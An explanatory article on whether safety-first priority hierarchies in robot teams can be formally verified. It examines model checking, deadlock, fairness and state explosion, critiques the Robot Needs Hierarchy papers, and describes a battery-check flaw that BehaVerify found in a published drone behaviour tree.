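# Can safety-first behaviour in robot teams be verified before the robots cooperate?

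## Safety-first hierarchies and what a formal check can show

A safety-first hierarchy is a fixed ranking of a robot's behaviours in which the robot must satisfy safety before it pursues any lower-ranked goal. Designers of robot teams use these rankings to decide in advance what a robot does when its goals conflict. For example, two warehouse robots might approach the same narrow aisle from opposite ends, each with a crate to deliver on the far side. Neither may hit the other, the shelves or a person. Each should also detect faults, whether its own laser scanner has failed or the other robot has stopped answering by radio. Their batteries are running down, the crates are due, and both deliveries would go faster if one robot let the other through. A safety-first hierarchy ranks avoiding collisions first, then detecting faults, and only then saving energy, completing the task and cooperating.

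A fixed order of priorities is appealing partly because engineers can check it before the robots meet. Formal verification means showing, by proof or by exhaustive search, that every behaviour of a mathematical model satisfies a stated property. A hundred safe passes through the aisle don't guarantee that the next will be safe. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) point out in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* that tests and simulations examine only part of what a program can do. A formal check covers all of it, but only as represented in the model and only for the property someone specified.

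### Gates, overrides and ranked rules

"Safety first" can mean at least three different arrangements, and a check of one tells an engineer little about the others.

A gate blocks every lower goal until a safety condition holds. Many times a second, the warehouse robot's program tests whether anything stands within, say, a metre, and while something does, the program does not move on to the battery or the crate. The needs hierarchy that Yang and Parasuraman propose for robot teams has roughly this form. A behaviour tree, which is a tree of conditions and actions that a program evaluates repeatedly from the root to choose the robot's next action, can produce the same effect if the safety branch comes first. The property to verify is that no lower-ranked behaviour ever runs while the safety condition is false. This property is limited because the condition describes only the present. A robot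 with a clear metre around it passes the gate, and may then pick up so much speed that it needs two metres to stop.

An override lets the rest of the software choose what to do and replaces the choice when it is dangerous. Luckcuck and colleagues describe a well-known version, the Simplex architecture, as a way to use unverified navigation algorithms. An advanced controller drives the robot while a simpler, verified controller stands by, and a decision module switches to the simple one when the advanced one is about to violate a safety property. Engineers then have far less to verify, but the timing of the switch becomes critical because a late switch cannot prevent a crash. The check has to show that whenever the decision module leaves the advanced controller in charge, the simple one could still bring the robot to safety. Engineers must also list the dangerous situations beforehand, and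 Luckcuck and colleagues consider a complete list extremely difficult to produce.

A robot's program can use a ranked list of rules to choose an action. It compares the available actions on the most important rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie. Suppose a robot can either swerve across a painted line and arrive late, or keep its lane and scrape another robot. Swerving breaks two rules and scraping breaks one, but the rule against collisions ranks above the other two, so the robot swerves. A formal check can confirm that the program always picks the best-ranked action. This doesn't prove that the robot will never collide, because every available action may lead to a collision.

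One ancestor of layered robot control is the "subsumption architecture" in Brooks's *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1986). Brooks divided control into levels of competence. At level 0 the robot avoids contact with objects, at level 1 it wanders, at level 2 it explores, and so on up to level 7, where it reasons about how objects behave and changes its plans accordingly. Brooks built level 0 first and did not alter it once it worked, but higher layers can override it. They do this by suppressing the signals of a lower layer, which keeps running without any information about the interference. On Brooks's robot, a level 1 module that steered the wandering course around obstacles replaced the commands of the level 0 module that made the robot flee from them, though a separate halt signal for objects dead ahead stayed in place. The robot ran for a number of hours without a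 collision, although Brooks admits that the moving obstacles around it were deliberately slow. The architecture did not give safety priority by definition, so whether safety won on a given occasion depended on how the designer had wired the layers.

### Why a robot that never moves passes

Verifying anything about the aisle requires a model, which is a mathematical description of the system's possible states and the steps between them. A small model is enough here. Each robot is either inside or outside the aisle, and a single token is either free or held by robot A or robot B. A robot can take the token if the token is free, enter the aisle if it holds the token, leave the aisle, and return the token once it is outside. Both robots start outside, and the token starts free.

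A property is a statement that is true or false of each possible run of the model. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) divided the properties one has to prove about a program into two kinds. A safety property states that something bad never happens, such as both robots being in the aisle at once. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, such as a waiting robot getting across. Lamport (2024) recalls in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* that Alpern and Schneider later showed that every such property is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property. A recording of a crash is enough to refute a safety property that forbids crashes, but no finite recording can refute a liveness property, because the waiting robot might still cross after the recording ends.

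A robot programmed never to move satisfies every property that forbids it to drive into something, provided it starts clear of everything. A team of such robots satisfies every collision property about its own members, and the proof is trivial. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, use the term "passive safety" for systems that remain safe as long as they do nothing. A drone in the air is not passively safe. With level 0 alone, Brooks's robot came close to never moving. It found a large empty space and sat there until something approached. A warehouse that specified only the absence of collisions could receive robots that meet the specification and do no work.

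Safety alone is therefore too weak a requirement. Suppose the designer divides the aisle into two halves, each with its own token. Robot A enters the western half, robot B enters the eastern half, and each waits for the half that the other occupies. This is a deadlock, a state in which robots wait for one another forever. The absence of deadlock is also a safety property ("the system never enters such a state"), but it does not follow from the absence of collisions, so designers have to state and check it separately. Even without deadlock, the crates may not arrive. The original model with one token has no deadlock, but robot A can keep taking the token, crossing and giving it back while B waits outside forever. Proving that B gets across requires a further assumption of fairness, for example that a waiting robot eventually receives its turn.

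### How the checks work, and what a failure means

Model checking is automatic exploration of all the states a model can reach. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009), who received the Turing Award for the method, describe its ingredients in their award lecture, *Model Checking*: a model with finitely many states, a property in a logic with operators such as "always" and "sometime", and a search procedure. For the aisle, two positions for each robot and three conditions of the token give twelve combinations. The checker begins at the starting state, follows every permitted step, records each new state, and stops when no new ones turn up. It finds five states, none of which has both robots inside. If the property fails, the checker returns a counterexample, a run that leads to the violation. Without the condition that a robot gives the token back only when it is outside, the counterexample has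 five steps: A takes the token, A enters, A gives the token back, B takes it, B enters. Clarke and colleagues remark that some people use model checkers for counterexamples alone. When the model is a simplification, it may permit a run that the full system does not, so engineers replay the counterexample on the more detailed model. If it is spurious, they refine the simplification and search again.

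Theorem proving replaces the search with an argument. The usual tool is an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that no step can break, so it always holds, however many states there are. Finding a suitable invariant is the hard part. The obvious candidate for the aisle, "the robots are never both inside", is true but cannot be proved this way on its own. It permits a state in which A is inside, B is outside and the token is free, and from there B can take the token and drive in. The model never reaches such a state, but the proof cannot exclude it until someone strengthens the condition to "any robot inside the aisle has the token". Every step preserves the stronger condition, and since there is only one token, the original property follows. When a proof fails, the engineer has a step that does not go through and no trace to explain it. The property may be false, the invariant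 may be too weak, or the proof may need another idea. This may be one reason why Luckcuck and colleagues, in a core set of 63 papers from 2007 to 2018, counted 32 that used model checking and 3 that used theorem proving.

Reachability analysis suits motion, where position and speed vary continuously. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) defines it as computing all the states a system can reach within a finite time, then testing whether any of them are undesirable. For example, two robots, A and B, treated as points, start five metres apart in an aisle and drive towards each other. Each robot's starting position is known to within 10 centimetres, and its speed is between 1.0 and 1.2 metres per second. Measured from A's estimated starting point, A is between 0.9 and 1.3 metres along the aisle after one second and between 1.9 and 2.5 after two. By then B is between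 2.5 and 3.1 metres along, so the two ranges touch and the analysis can no longer rule out a collision, as it could until that moment.

For models that mix continuous motion with sudden switches, such as a change from driving to braking, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the system can reach a given state. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) explains that many tools therefore compute a set containing every state the system can reach within limits on time and the number of switches, and possibly some states it cannot reach. If this set contains no bad states, the system is safe within those limits. If it does contain bad states, the system may still be safe, because *Safe & Robust Reachability Analysis of Hybrid Systems* (2017) notes that the set can include bad states the system never reaches.

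### Ten robots with a thousand states each

Formal checking gets harder when robots interact, because the checker must consider combinations of their states. If each robot has *m* states, *n* robots can have up to *m*ⁿ joint states. With 1,000 states per robot, two robots can have up to a million joint states, which is about the number that Clarke and colleagues in 2009 considered manageable by listing states one at a time. Ten such robots can have up to 10³⁰. A computer that examined a billion joint states per second would need about 30 trillion years to check them all.

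Formal checks can sometimes handle very large numbers of joint states. Symbolic methods store large sets of states as compact formulas and work on whole sets at once, and by 2009 they had handled systems of more than 10¹²⁰ states. They depend on regularity in the system, so an engineer cannot tell from the number of states alone whether a check will finish. If all the robots run the same program, the check can also record only how many robots are in each state, rather than which ones. Farrell, Luckcuck and Fisher (2018), in *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods*, mention this counting method as a remedy for swarms. It reduces the roughly 5 × 10⁴⁷ joint states of a hundred identical robots with three states each to 5,151 possible counts, but it still leaves roughly 3 × 10²³ for ten robots with 1,000 states each. The method does not apply to teams whose members differ, and a result for ten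 robots does not automatically hold for eleven.

Theorem proving avoids the explosion, at the price of more human work. The tempting alternative is not to look at joint states at all.

### From safe robots to a safe team

Even if engineers have verified each robot's safety layer, and safety outranks everything else in each robot, it does not follow that the team is safe. Those facts concern individual robots, while joint safety is the safety of the whole group when its members act together.

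Verifying that each robot puts safety first does not by itself show that the team is safe. Suppose each robot has a verified rule for avoiding an oncoming obstacle by swerving to one side, and the proof assumes that the obstacle continues straight ahead. When two robots meet in the aisle, A swerves to its left and B to its right, which is the same side of the aisle, and they collide. The ranking does not prevent this, because both robots are already correctly carrying out their highest-ranked behaviour, avoiding obstacles. It does rule out accidents in which a robot sacrifices safety to arrive on time.

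Lamport's 1977 paper describes the same difficulty in concurrent programs, using the example of two processes that share a buffer, one putting messages in and the other taking them out. Lamport first proves that each process, taken alone, preserves the conditions attached to its own steps. This does not establish the conditions for the whole program, because a step of one process can make false a condition that the other relies on. The proof must also show that every condition in one process remains true after every step of the other, a requirement now called interference freedom. In the retrospective, Lamport explains that what one must prove about one process therefore depends on the conditions attached to the others, so the proof cannot be split into independent parts. For robots, whoever does the check has to know what the other robot may do, either from its program or from a promise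 about its behaviour.

Such a promise is an assume-guarantee contract, which states what an agent will do if others behave as it assumes. With contracts for both robots, the inference can become valid. Clarke and colleagues were cautious about this approach in general, because finding the right assumptions may take as much work as verifying the whole system at once. In robotics, the assumption often stays implicit. Other robots are part of each robot's environment, and designers who model that environment frequently treat it as static and known.

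The inference depends on assumptions about the other robots' behaviour. It also assumes that the software implements the ranking as intended, that the model matches the machine, and that the robots notice faults in time.

Engineers usually verify the ranking as a specification, and people then write the code from it. For robot swarms they often write it by hand, and Luckcuck and colleagues warn that formal methods then often do not guarantee that the program matches the verified specification. Getting from specification to code is harder still when a team's components use several programming languages. A single pair of branches in the wrong order would be enough to stop a robot from putting safety first.

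The model may not account for slippery floors or worn brakes. The workshop report by Farrell and colleagues describes a robotic arm for grasping space debris, where hardware tests exposed limitations in the requirements that simulation had not. Rough models can still be useful. Luckcuck and colleagues cite a study by Sotiropoulos and colleagues in which a crude simulation reproduced all but one of 33 bugs from a robot's field tests. That result is encouraging for finding software errors, but it is weaker evidence that a rough model can predict braking distances.

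Faults are the most direct problem for the ranking. A runtime monitor, a program that watches a running robot and reports or reacts when it violates a stated property, can catch many of them, but not instantly. If the monitor takes two seconds to recognise a dead scanner, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels three metres blind. The order of the layers also matters, because collision avoidance is at the top and relies on sensors that a lower layer is supposed to check. If the scanner reports an obstacle that is not there, a strict gate keeps the program in the collision-avoidance layer, so it never reaches the fault detection that would have found the broken scanner.

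## The Robot Needs Hierarchy and its simulated robot teams

*Hierarchical Needs Based Self-Adaptive Framework For Cooperative Multi-Robot System* (Yang and Parasuraman, 2020) proposes a safety-first hierarchy for whole teams of robots, called the Robot Needs Hierarchy. It is the core of the paper's Self-Adaptive Swarm System, a framework in which robots divide tasks among themselves without a central controller. The hierarchy has five levels. A robot first attends to safety, which covers conflicts with other robots, attacks and the protection of people. It then attends to its basic needs, chiefly energy and time. At the third level, capability, it compares its hardware with what the task requires. At the fourth, team cooperation, it weighs the benefit to the group against drawbacks such as distance. The fifth level, self-upgrade, is for learning from experience.

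Each level of the hierarchy is a precondition for the one above it. A robot with an empty battery recharges before it finishes its task, and a robot on course to hit a neighbour avoids the collision before it recharges.

Yang and Parasuraman based this ranking on the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of human needs, which puts physical needs such as food and water first and safety second. They swapped the two. In the doctoral dissertation *Self-Adaptive Swarm System*, Yang (2022) explains that safety comes first to protect whoever works with the robots, including people. A hungry person may reasonably take a risk to get food, but a robot low on charge should not push past a person to reach the charger.

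### What counts as safety

The dissertation describes the first level as features "such as collision detection, fault detection" that keep the robot, humans and friendly robots safe. *Utility Theory based Cognitive Modeling in the Application of Robotics* (Yang, 2023) keeps this wording, but *Self-Adaptive Swarm System (SASS)*, Yang's two-page summary of the doctoral project, instead lists collision avoidance and human-safety control. The difference matters for verification because a robot can detect every collision without avoiding any. Collision detection and fault detection also share a level, so the hierarchy does not determine what a robot should do if its scanner reports an obstacle while a self-test reports that the scanner is broken.

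Other features also sit at different levels in different publications. Communication is a capability need in the 2020 framework and a basic need in the dissertation, while *Needs-driven Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Cooperation in Rescue Missions* (Yang and Parasuraman, 2020) lists communication range among the safety needs. *How Can Robots Trust Each Other For Better Cooperation?* (Yang and Parasuraman, 2021) classes a robot's health as a safety need, while the dissertation classes it as a capability need. These differences may be sensible adaptations to different missions, but a proof about one list of needs does not apply to another.

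The dissertation also loosens the order of needs in complex situations, where it allows needs from several levels to be active at once. One need dominates the decision, and lower-level needs are more likely to dominate. This is weaker than a gate because a task sometimes dominates safety, so a model checker would find a run in which a robot pursues its task while unsafe.

### How the robots reach agreement

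Each robot in the framework repeats the same cycle. It perceives its surroundings, exchanges data with the others, makes a plan, negotiates over differences and, once all robots agree, carries out the plan.

Each robot exchanges data only with its neighbours, repeatedly merging their data with its own until every robot holds the same data about the whole group, a state Yang and Parasuraman call "Information Equilibrium". Planning then has three stages. In selection, each robot works out how to divide the team among the tasks using the least total energy. In formation, it assigns the members of each group to the corners of a regular polygon around the task, starting with the northernmost corner and going clockwise. In routing, it picks the shortest path to its own corner.

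Each robot does this planning for itself, so the plans can differ. One robot's plan may send robot 7 to the first task while another's sends it to the second. The robots resolve such conflicts with a priority queue, an ordered list of robots. Each robot sorts the list by some criterion, such as lowest battery first, and sends the result to the others. If all the lists are identical, the robots act on them. If not, they sort by the next criterion and exchange lists again. In the routing stage, a robot can only drive at constant speed or stop, and when robots' routes conflict, the queue determines which of them may drive.

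As a ranking of behaviours, the hierarchy determines what one robot does next, but in the negotiation algorithm it supplies the criteria for deciding which robot goes first. The algorithm takes a list of potential collisions as input, so other software has to find them, and no step tests whether a robot is currently safe. The rescue paper comes closer to a gate by arranging the levels as conditions in a behaviour tree, a structure that engineers can verify on its own.

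### Reading the algorithms as a verifier would

Yang and Parasuraman published their algorithms as pseudocode, an outline of a program in near-English. The following is a literal reading of that outline, but their simulation program may have handled these cases differently.

The exchange loop runs until a robot holds *n* records, where *n* is the number of robots in the group. If one robot in a group of 20 loses its radio before sending anything, the other 19 can collect at most 19 records. The pseudocode has no time limit and no step that lowers *n*, so they keep asking each other for the twentieth record and the entire team stops. A table of states in the dissertation supports this reading, since a robot stays in its current state until it has heard back from all the others.

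If the robots stand still while they exchange data, they stay safe but never complete a task, and their batteries run down. In the 2020 simulations, standing still uses 0.04% of the battery per step and a round of communication uses 0.01%. If each round of waiting uses both, a robot that starts at 90% is flat after 1,800 rounds. The loop doesn't let it leave to recharge, even though energy is the second most important need. If the exchange begins while robots are driving, as it might when a new task arrives, even their safety depends on what they do while they wait, which the pseudocode doesn't specify. Fault detection, which the dissertation puts in the first level of the hierarchy, is meant to recognise a silent robot, but the exchange loop doesn't include it.

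A less obvious problem with the negotiation loop is that a tie between two robots can cancel a more important criterion. Say robot A has 40% of its battery left while B and C both have 80%, and the first criterion is lowest battery first. All three robots put A first, but B and C are tied, so one robot may produce the order A, B, C and another A, C, B. Because the lists differ, the robots move on to the next criterion, task urgency. C's task is the most urgent and A's the least. A strict ranking would use urgency only to break the tie, which gives A, C, B. The pseudocode instead sorts the original list again by urgency alone, which gives C, B, A. The robots now agree, but A comes last despite having the lowest battery. Keeping the earlier criteria and using later ones only for ties would easily fix this, and a formal check of the ranking would very likely have caught it. The loop also lacks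 an instruction for when the criteria run out and the lists still differ, which the robots could avoid by using their identification numbers as a final tie-breaker.

Robots can agree perfectly on the queue and still collide. The agreement algorithm only compares their lists, so it would accept one that leads to a crash if every robot had the same list. A proof of safety would also need a model of motion, including how fast the robots drive and where they stop.

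In the 2021 paper on trust, Yang and Parasuraman describe the rule for potential collisions more fully. The robot with the highest priority moves while the others stop, and this repeats until no conflicts remain. If none of them can move, another algorithm swaps the robot at the head of the priority list with another, so that each gets a chance to move. This helps when some robot in the group has a free path, but not when two robots meet head-on in an aisle one robot wide and can only drive forward or stop, because each blocks the other regardless of priority. They would need to reverse or plan new routes, and the swapping algorithm does neither.

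### What the simulations measured

Yang and Parasuraman simulated up to 20 robots in the Common Open Research Emulator, a network simulator, to see how priorities affect a team. They left out obstacles and considered only the three lower levels of the hierarchy. All the robots were identical, so the capability level depended only on task priorities. Twenty robots was the simulator's practical limit, although a table comparing the framework with others lists the framework's scale as more than 100.

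Yang and Parasuraman compared four priority rules, with ten trials for each rule when the robots knew all tasks from the start. Two rules favoured robots with high batteries and two favoured robots with low batteries, and some also considered how urgent the tasks were. Favouring low batteries led to fewer conflicts and lower energy use. The best rule in the first set of trials put urgent tasks first and low batteries second, which reverses the hierarchy's order of energy before tasks. This does not threaten safety, because the rule only determines which robot the team serves first. The rule that considered low batteries also produced fewer conflicts than an existing method of collision-aware task assignment, which they had adapted to run inside their framework.

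Resolving conflicts used a lot of energy. In the trials with tasks known from the start, negotiation and agreement took almost a third of the energy. In another experiment, the team received three tasks one after another, under the rule that put urgent tasks first and low batteries second. The robots used a mean of 56.62 points of energy when they took conflicts into account and 41.20 when they ignored them, so conflict resolution accounted for about 15 of the 57 points. With two other patterns of task arrival, it accounted for 11 of 40 and 9 of 39. These figures are energy used, not charge remaining, although the table is headed "Energy Level Comparison". The accompanying text refers to a higher battery level consumed when the robots consider collisions, and it describes the rules with the lower figures as the best.

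Real robots could not save this energy by ignoring conflicts, because they would drive into each other. The comparison is still a useful estimate of how much energy coordination takes, which grows with the team. As Yang and Parasuraman went from five robots with one task to 20 robots with four tasks, conflicts rose rapidly and communication took a larger share of the energy. They conclude that having every robot communicate with every other is inefficient for large teams.

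The simulations provide little evidence about safety. Yang and Parasuraman measured energy, distance travelled and conflicts between plans, but did not report how many collisions occurred. A low number of conflicts means that the robots seldom had to negotiate, but does not show whether each negotiation worked. There were also no obstacles, so the robots only had to avoid each other.

### A proof about rescues

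The group proved a mathematical result about performance, not safety. In the rescue paper, Yang and Parasuraman consider three types of robot: carriers with a lot of room for victims, suppliers with a lot of rescue equipment, and observers that can see far. Rescuing one victim uses one unit of room and one of equipment. They derive that a mixed team is expected to rescue more victims in a limited time than a team of one type.

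An example with invented numbers shows why. A carrier has room for eight victims but equipment for one, and a supplier has room for one but equipment for eight. Nine carriers have room for 72 victims but equipment for nine, so they can rescue nine per trip. Five carriers and four suppliers have room for 44 and equipment for 37, so they can rescue 37.

The derivation depends on strong simplifications. The obstacles are identical and scattered at random, the number a robot encounters follows a Poisson distribution (a standard model for counts of random events), and observers can see almost without limit. Each obstacle takes up a fixed average amount of a robot's time and energy. Robots in this model cannot crash, so no proof about the model could show that robots avoid collisions.

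Yang and Parasuraman also conclude that mixed teams use less energy than uniform ones, but their mathematics is inconsistent. In their formulas, each rescue uses one unit of energy and all other energy use is the same for the two teams they compare, so the team that rescues more victims must use more energy in total. Their inequality for rescues requires the mixed team to save more victims than the uniform one, but their inequality for energy requires it to save fewer. The formulas do imply that the mixed team uses less energy *per rescue*, because the energy used for travel is divided among more victims. They also measured energy per rescue in their simulations, and found it lower for cooperating mixed teams.

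Those simulations ran ten trials per scenario, again without obstacles, and part of the advantage was built into their speed settings. For safety, carriers on their own drove at a tenth of the observers' speed, and they doubled their speed when observers helped them. The robots used a simple version of the negotiation mechanism to avoid each other, but the proof does not cover that mechanism.

### Safety as an expected value

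The trust paper turns the levels of the hierarchy into numbers. A robot's safety needs are a sum over its safety features:

N = W₁ · P(W₁ | P, C) + W₂ · P(W₂ | P, C) + …

Each W is the weight of a feature, and each P(W | P, C) is its probability given what the robot perceives (P) and what other robots communicate (C). The sum is an expected value, an average in which likelier outcomes count for more. The dissertation uses the same kind of sum and calls it an expectation of needs.

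Suppose a robot gives a weight of 50 to having a clear path and 50 to having a working scanner. If the path is clear with probability 0.9 and the scanner certainly works, the safety value is 0.9 × 50 + 50 = 95 out of 100, even though there is a one in ten chance that something is in the way. A robot whose path is certainly clear but whose scanner has a one in ten chance of being broken also scores 95, although it should behave differently.

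Even proving an invariant about the safety value, such as that it never falls below 95, would not rule out collisions. Small risks also add up. If each meeting between two robots carries an independent 1% risk of collision, the chance of at least one collision in 100 meetings is about 63%.

The formulas do not create a gate either. The formula for basic needs conditions its probabilities on the safety value, but it returns a number whether that value is high or low. For the hierarchy to block anything, someone has to specify how much safety is enough. In the trust paper's simulations, a robot must go to a resting place if its battery or health falls below 30%. That rule is simple enough to verify, but the paper does not give a similar threshold for the risk of collision.

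Yang and Parasuraman use these numbers to measure how far robots should trust each other. They multiply each of a robot's needs by a weight and divide by the total to get each need's share. They then compare two robots' shares using relative entropy, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and call the result "relative needs entropy". A lower value means more trust. In one example, a robot has values of 86 for safety, 120 for energy and 30 for health, with weights of 6, 4 and 2. Its entropy is 0.0005 relative to a robot with values of 80, 115 and 25, and 0.0037 relative to one with 20, 30 and 10, so it trusts the former more.

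This kind of trust measures similarity, so it can be misleading about safety. The calculation uses each value's share of the total and ignores the overall level. A robot with values of 8.6, 12 and 3 has the same shares as the first robot, so the entropy between them is zero and trust is at its maximum, even though the first robot's safety value is ten times as high. Two robots with equally unreliable scanners could therefore trust each other completely.

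The measure may still be useful for forming groups, which Yang and Parasuraman tested by simulating twelve robots in a rescue mission with debris and radiation. They split the robots into two groups, one for an easy task and one for a hard task. Over ten trials, grouping by trust rescued the most victims in total and did especially well on the hard task, but sending the nearest robots worked better on the easy task. As in the other simulations, the reported results cover rescues, energy and health, but don't include a count of collisions.

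### From ranked needs to learned weights

A later paper, *Innate-Values-driven Reinforcement Learning Based Cognitive Modeling* (Yang, 2024), replaces the fixed order of needs with weights that a neural network generates from the situation. It describes a program that learns by trial and error and receives a reward after each action. The reward is a weighted sum of how well the action serves each need. Enough progress on a task can therefore make up for a loss of safety, which cannot happen under a strict ranking.

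The learning process could favour such trades, because training searches for both the weights and the actions that bring the highest reward. For example, if a robot is in danger but close to its goal, its action might score 2 for safety and 9 for the task. With weights of 0.7 for safety and 0.3 for the task, the reward is 4.1. Swapping the weights raises it to 6.9. The program can therefore increase its reward by giving less weight to the need it is failing to meet. It is unclear whether this happened in the experiments, but the published equations set no minimum weight for safety.

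Yang tested the single-agent version in VIZDoom, a platform based on a video game. Yang (2024), in *Innate-Values-driven Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Multi-Agent Cognitive Modeling*, extends the method to teams and tests it in battles from the strategy game StarCraft, where it won more often than the methods it was compared with. The paper leaves tests on real robot teams for future work. To verify that such a team puts safety first, an engineer would have to prove that the weights a trained network produces prioritise safety in every situation the robots might meet, instead of checking the order of a short list.

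## Checking priorities in a drone's behaviour tree

In a behaviour tree, an engineer can read a robot's priorities from the order of the branches, and a model checker can test whether that order holds in every state the robot can reach. Game programmers developed behaviour trees to control computer characters. Ögren and Sprague explain in *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems* (2022) that the programmers were reacting to the drawbacks of finite state machines, in which each behaviour contains the rules for switching to other behaviours. With N behaviours there can be N² such rules. A branch of a behaviour tree only has to report its status, so designers can change one branch without editing the rest.

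Ögren and Sprague's main example is a mobile robot with a gripper. Its goals, from most to least important, are to be in a safe area, stay within range of its charger, deliver an object and return to the charger. Yang and Parasuraman arrange their rescue robots' needs in the same kind of tree.

### How a tick travels through the tree

A program runs a behaviour tree by sending a signal called a tick to its root at regular intervals, often many times a second. The tick passes down the tree, and each node that receives it returns success, failure or running to its parent. The nodes at the ends of the branches are conditions and actions. A condition checks, for example, whether the battery is above a certain level, and returns success or failure. An action, such as flying to a waypoint, returns running until it finishes or fails.

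The nodes in between determine which branch receives the tick. A sequence ticks its children from left to right until one returns failure or running, then returns the same result. A selector, also known as a fallback, ticks its children in the same order but stops at the first one that returns success or running.

In this example, a drone's behaviour tree has a sequence at the root and three branches below it. The left branch handles safety and is a selector with the condition "path clear" and the action "back away". The middle branch handles the battery and is a selector with the condition "battery not critical" and the action "land". The right branch is the task, the action "fly to the waypoint".

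At the first tick, the path is clear, so the safety selector returns success without ticking the back-away action. The battery is fine, so the battery selector returns success too. The root then ticks the task, the drone sets off, and the action returns running.

Before the second tick, the battery drops to critical. The root starts again from the left. The path is still clear, but the battery condition now returns failure, so the selector ticks "land", which returns running. The root stops there, the task receives no tick, and the drone lands.

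The drone lands only because the root starts from the left at every tick. Nodes that do this are *reactive*. A sequence *with memory* resumes at the child that was running. If the root had memory, the second tick would go straight to "fly to the waypoint", and the drone would keep flying on a critical battery until it arrived. Designers use memory so that a drone on its way to its third waypoint doesn't take off again or go back to the first.

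The two kinds are easy to confuse because software libraries use the same name for both. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) notes that a plain sequence in the library PyTrees is what another library, BehaviorTree.CPP, calls a reactive sequence. An engineer who moves a tree between libraries could therefore lose the priority of safety even while keeping every name and branch the same.

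Some published safety claims mention only the order of the branches. *Active Inference and Behavior Trees for Reactive Action Planning and Execution* (2020) adds safety guarantees to a robot's planner by making the safety condition the leftmost child of a sequence. *Improving the Modularity of AUV Control Systems using Behaviour Trees* (2018) concludes that an underwater vehicle's tree monitors safety "at every moment in time" before moving on to other tasks. Such claims hold only if every sequence and selector between the root and the safety condition is reactive.

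### A low battery hides a critical one

Serbinowska and colleagues found a failure of this kind in a published drone tree. The tree comes from *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (Ingrand, 2025), which presents BT2Fiacre, a tool that translates behaviour trees into a formal language for model checking. The translation can also run the robot, so the software in use is closer to the verified model.

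Ingrand's drone searches an area with its camera at heights of two, four and six metres. A reactive sequence near the root first handles the battery, then checks that the drone's position is known, and then runs the mission. The drone should land if the battery is critical and fly to a charging station if it is only low.

BehaVerify, the tool of Serbinowska and colleagues, translates a tree and a description of its environment into a model for an existing model checker, nuXmv. They rebuilt Ingrand's tree as closely as the different node types allowed and checked this invariant:

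Main active ⇒ (battery critical ⇒ Land₁ active)

In words, whenever the main part of the tree is active and the battery is critical, the emergency landing must be active too. The invariant is false. Serbinowska and colleagues show the tick in which it fails, and Ingrand's tree explains how the drone gets there:

1. The tree measures the battery and finds it low. Because it is not critical, the landing action receives no tick.
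2. The battery branch, which is a sequence with memory, moves on to its last child. This child sends the drone to the charging station and returns running, and the sequence stores its place.
3. During the flight, the battery drops from low to critical.
4. At the next tick, the reactive sequence correctly starts with the battery branch. That branch resumes at its last child and skips both the measurement and the test for a critical battery. The drone flies on towards the station.

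The battery branch therefore came first at every tick, as the designer intended, but during the flight to the station the tick went to the flight action instead of the battery check. The generated code in Ingrand's appendix for a sequence with the same three children confirms this behaviour. When the third child returns running, the code stores the number 3 and resumes from that child at the next tick, so the drone does not check its battery again until the flight ends. Ingrand's engine ticks ten times a second, so a 20-second flight would mean about 200 ticks without a battery measurement.

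Ingrand had proved an almost identical-sounding property, that a critical battery leads to an attempt to land. However, the formula applies only when the tree has just measured the battery. It holds for the flawed tree because it requires nothing while the tree skips the measurement. Only the measuring action updates the battery variable in Ingrand's tree, so the variable also stays at "low" during the flight whatever happens to the physical battery.

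Serbinowska and colleagues stress that BT2Fiacre could express their invariant and should in principle be able to refute it. They credit the discovery to fast verification and specifications that took little effort to write, which together let them check more properties. Speed probably helped, but the wording of the property mattered more, since a faster check of Ingrand's formula would still have returned "true".

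Serbinowska and colleagues also redesigned the tree to be reactive, storing the drone's progress in shared variables instead of in nodes with memory. The original tree has about 7.5 million reachable states, and BehaVerify took 86.87 seconds to confirm that the drone stays within its height limit. The redesigned tree has about 95,000 reachable states, and the same check took 0.48 seconds. They report the result of the battery check only for the original tree.

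BT2Fiacre did not finish the height check on either version within the five-minute limit on the same computer with 16 GB of memory. Ingrand had completed the check on a machine with 256 GB, where building the set of 49 million reachable states took an hour and 16 minutes and the check took another four minutes. Serbinowska and colleagues describe BehaVerify as several orders of magnitude faster. For the original tree, the timeout only shows that BehaVerify was at least three times as fast, but for the redesigned tree it was at least 600 times as fast.

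Moving memory from nodes into shared variables does not by itself prevent a robot from acting on old information. One train's tree sets a variable when the train stops, and no branch ever resets it. BehaVerify showed that this tree violates the safety property. *A comparison between the Behavior Tree BIP and the Behavior Tree Fiacre*, a web page from LAAS, Ingrand's laboratory in France, reports the same result with BT2Fiacre: if the tree runs in a loop, the train can move with its doors open.

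In a reactive tree, an action can also keep running after the tree stops ticking it. In Ingrand's *Documentation for BT2Fiacre*, screenshots of a related drone tree show the mission branch still marked as running during an emergency landing. The tree halts that branch only after the landing is complete. Whether the old flight command interferes with the landing depends on the software that carries out both commands.

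### One transition per tick

Much of BehaVerify's speed comes from how it models a tick. The obvious method would make each visit to a node a separate transition. Serbinowska and colleagues count 15 transitions in two ticks of a five-node tree. The model would also have to record which node is active and what each leaf has returned, which multiplies the number of possible states.

BehaVerify turns the whole tick into a single transition, which Serbinowska and colleagues call "fastforwarding". This works because each node runs at most once per tick, in an order the tree determines, and because the model assumes that the environment changes only between ticks. The tool can therefore calculate everything that happens during a tick from the values at the start. For example, if one node adds 1 to a variable x and a later node reads x, the tool inserts x + 1 at the later node instead of storing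 an intermediate state. If a node may send the drone either north or south, the single transition branches into two. Properties can still refer to values in the middle of a tick.

Fastforwarding computes exactly the same result for each tick as the step-by-step method, and the two methods agreed in every test that both completed.

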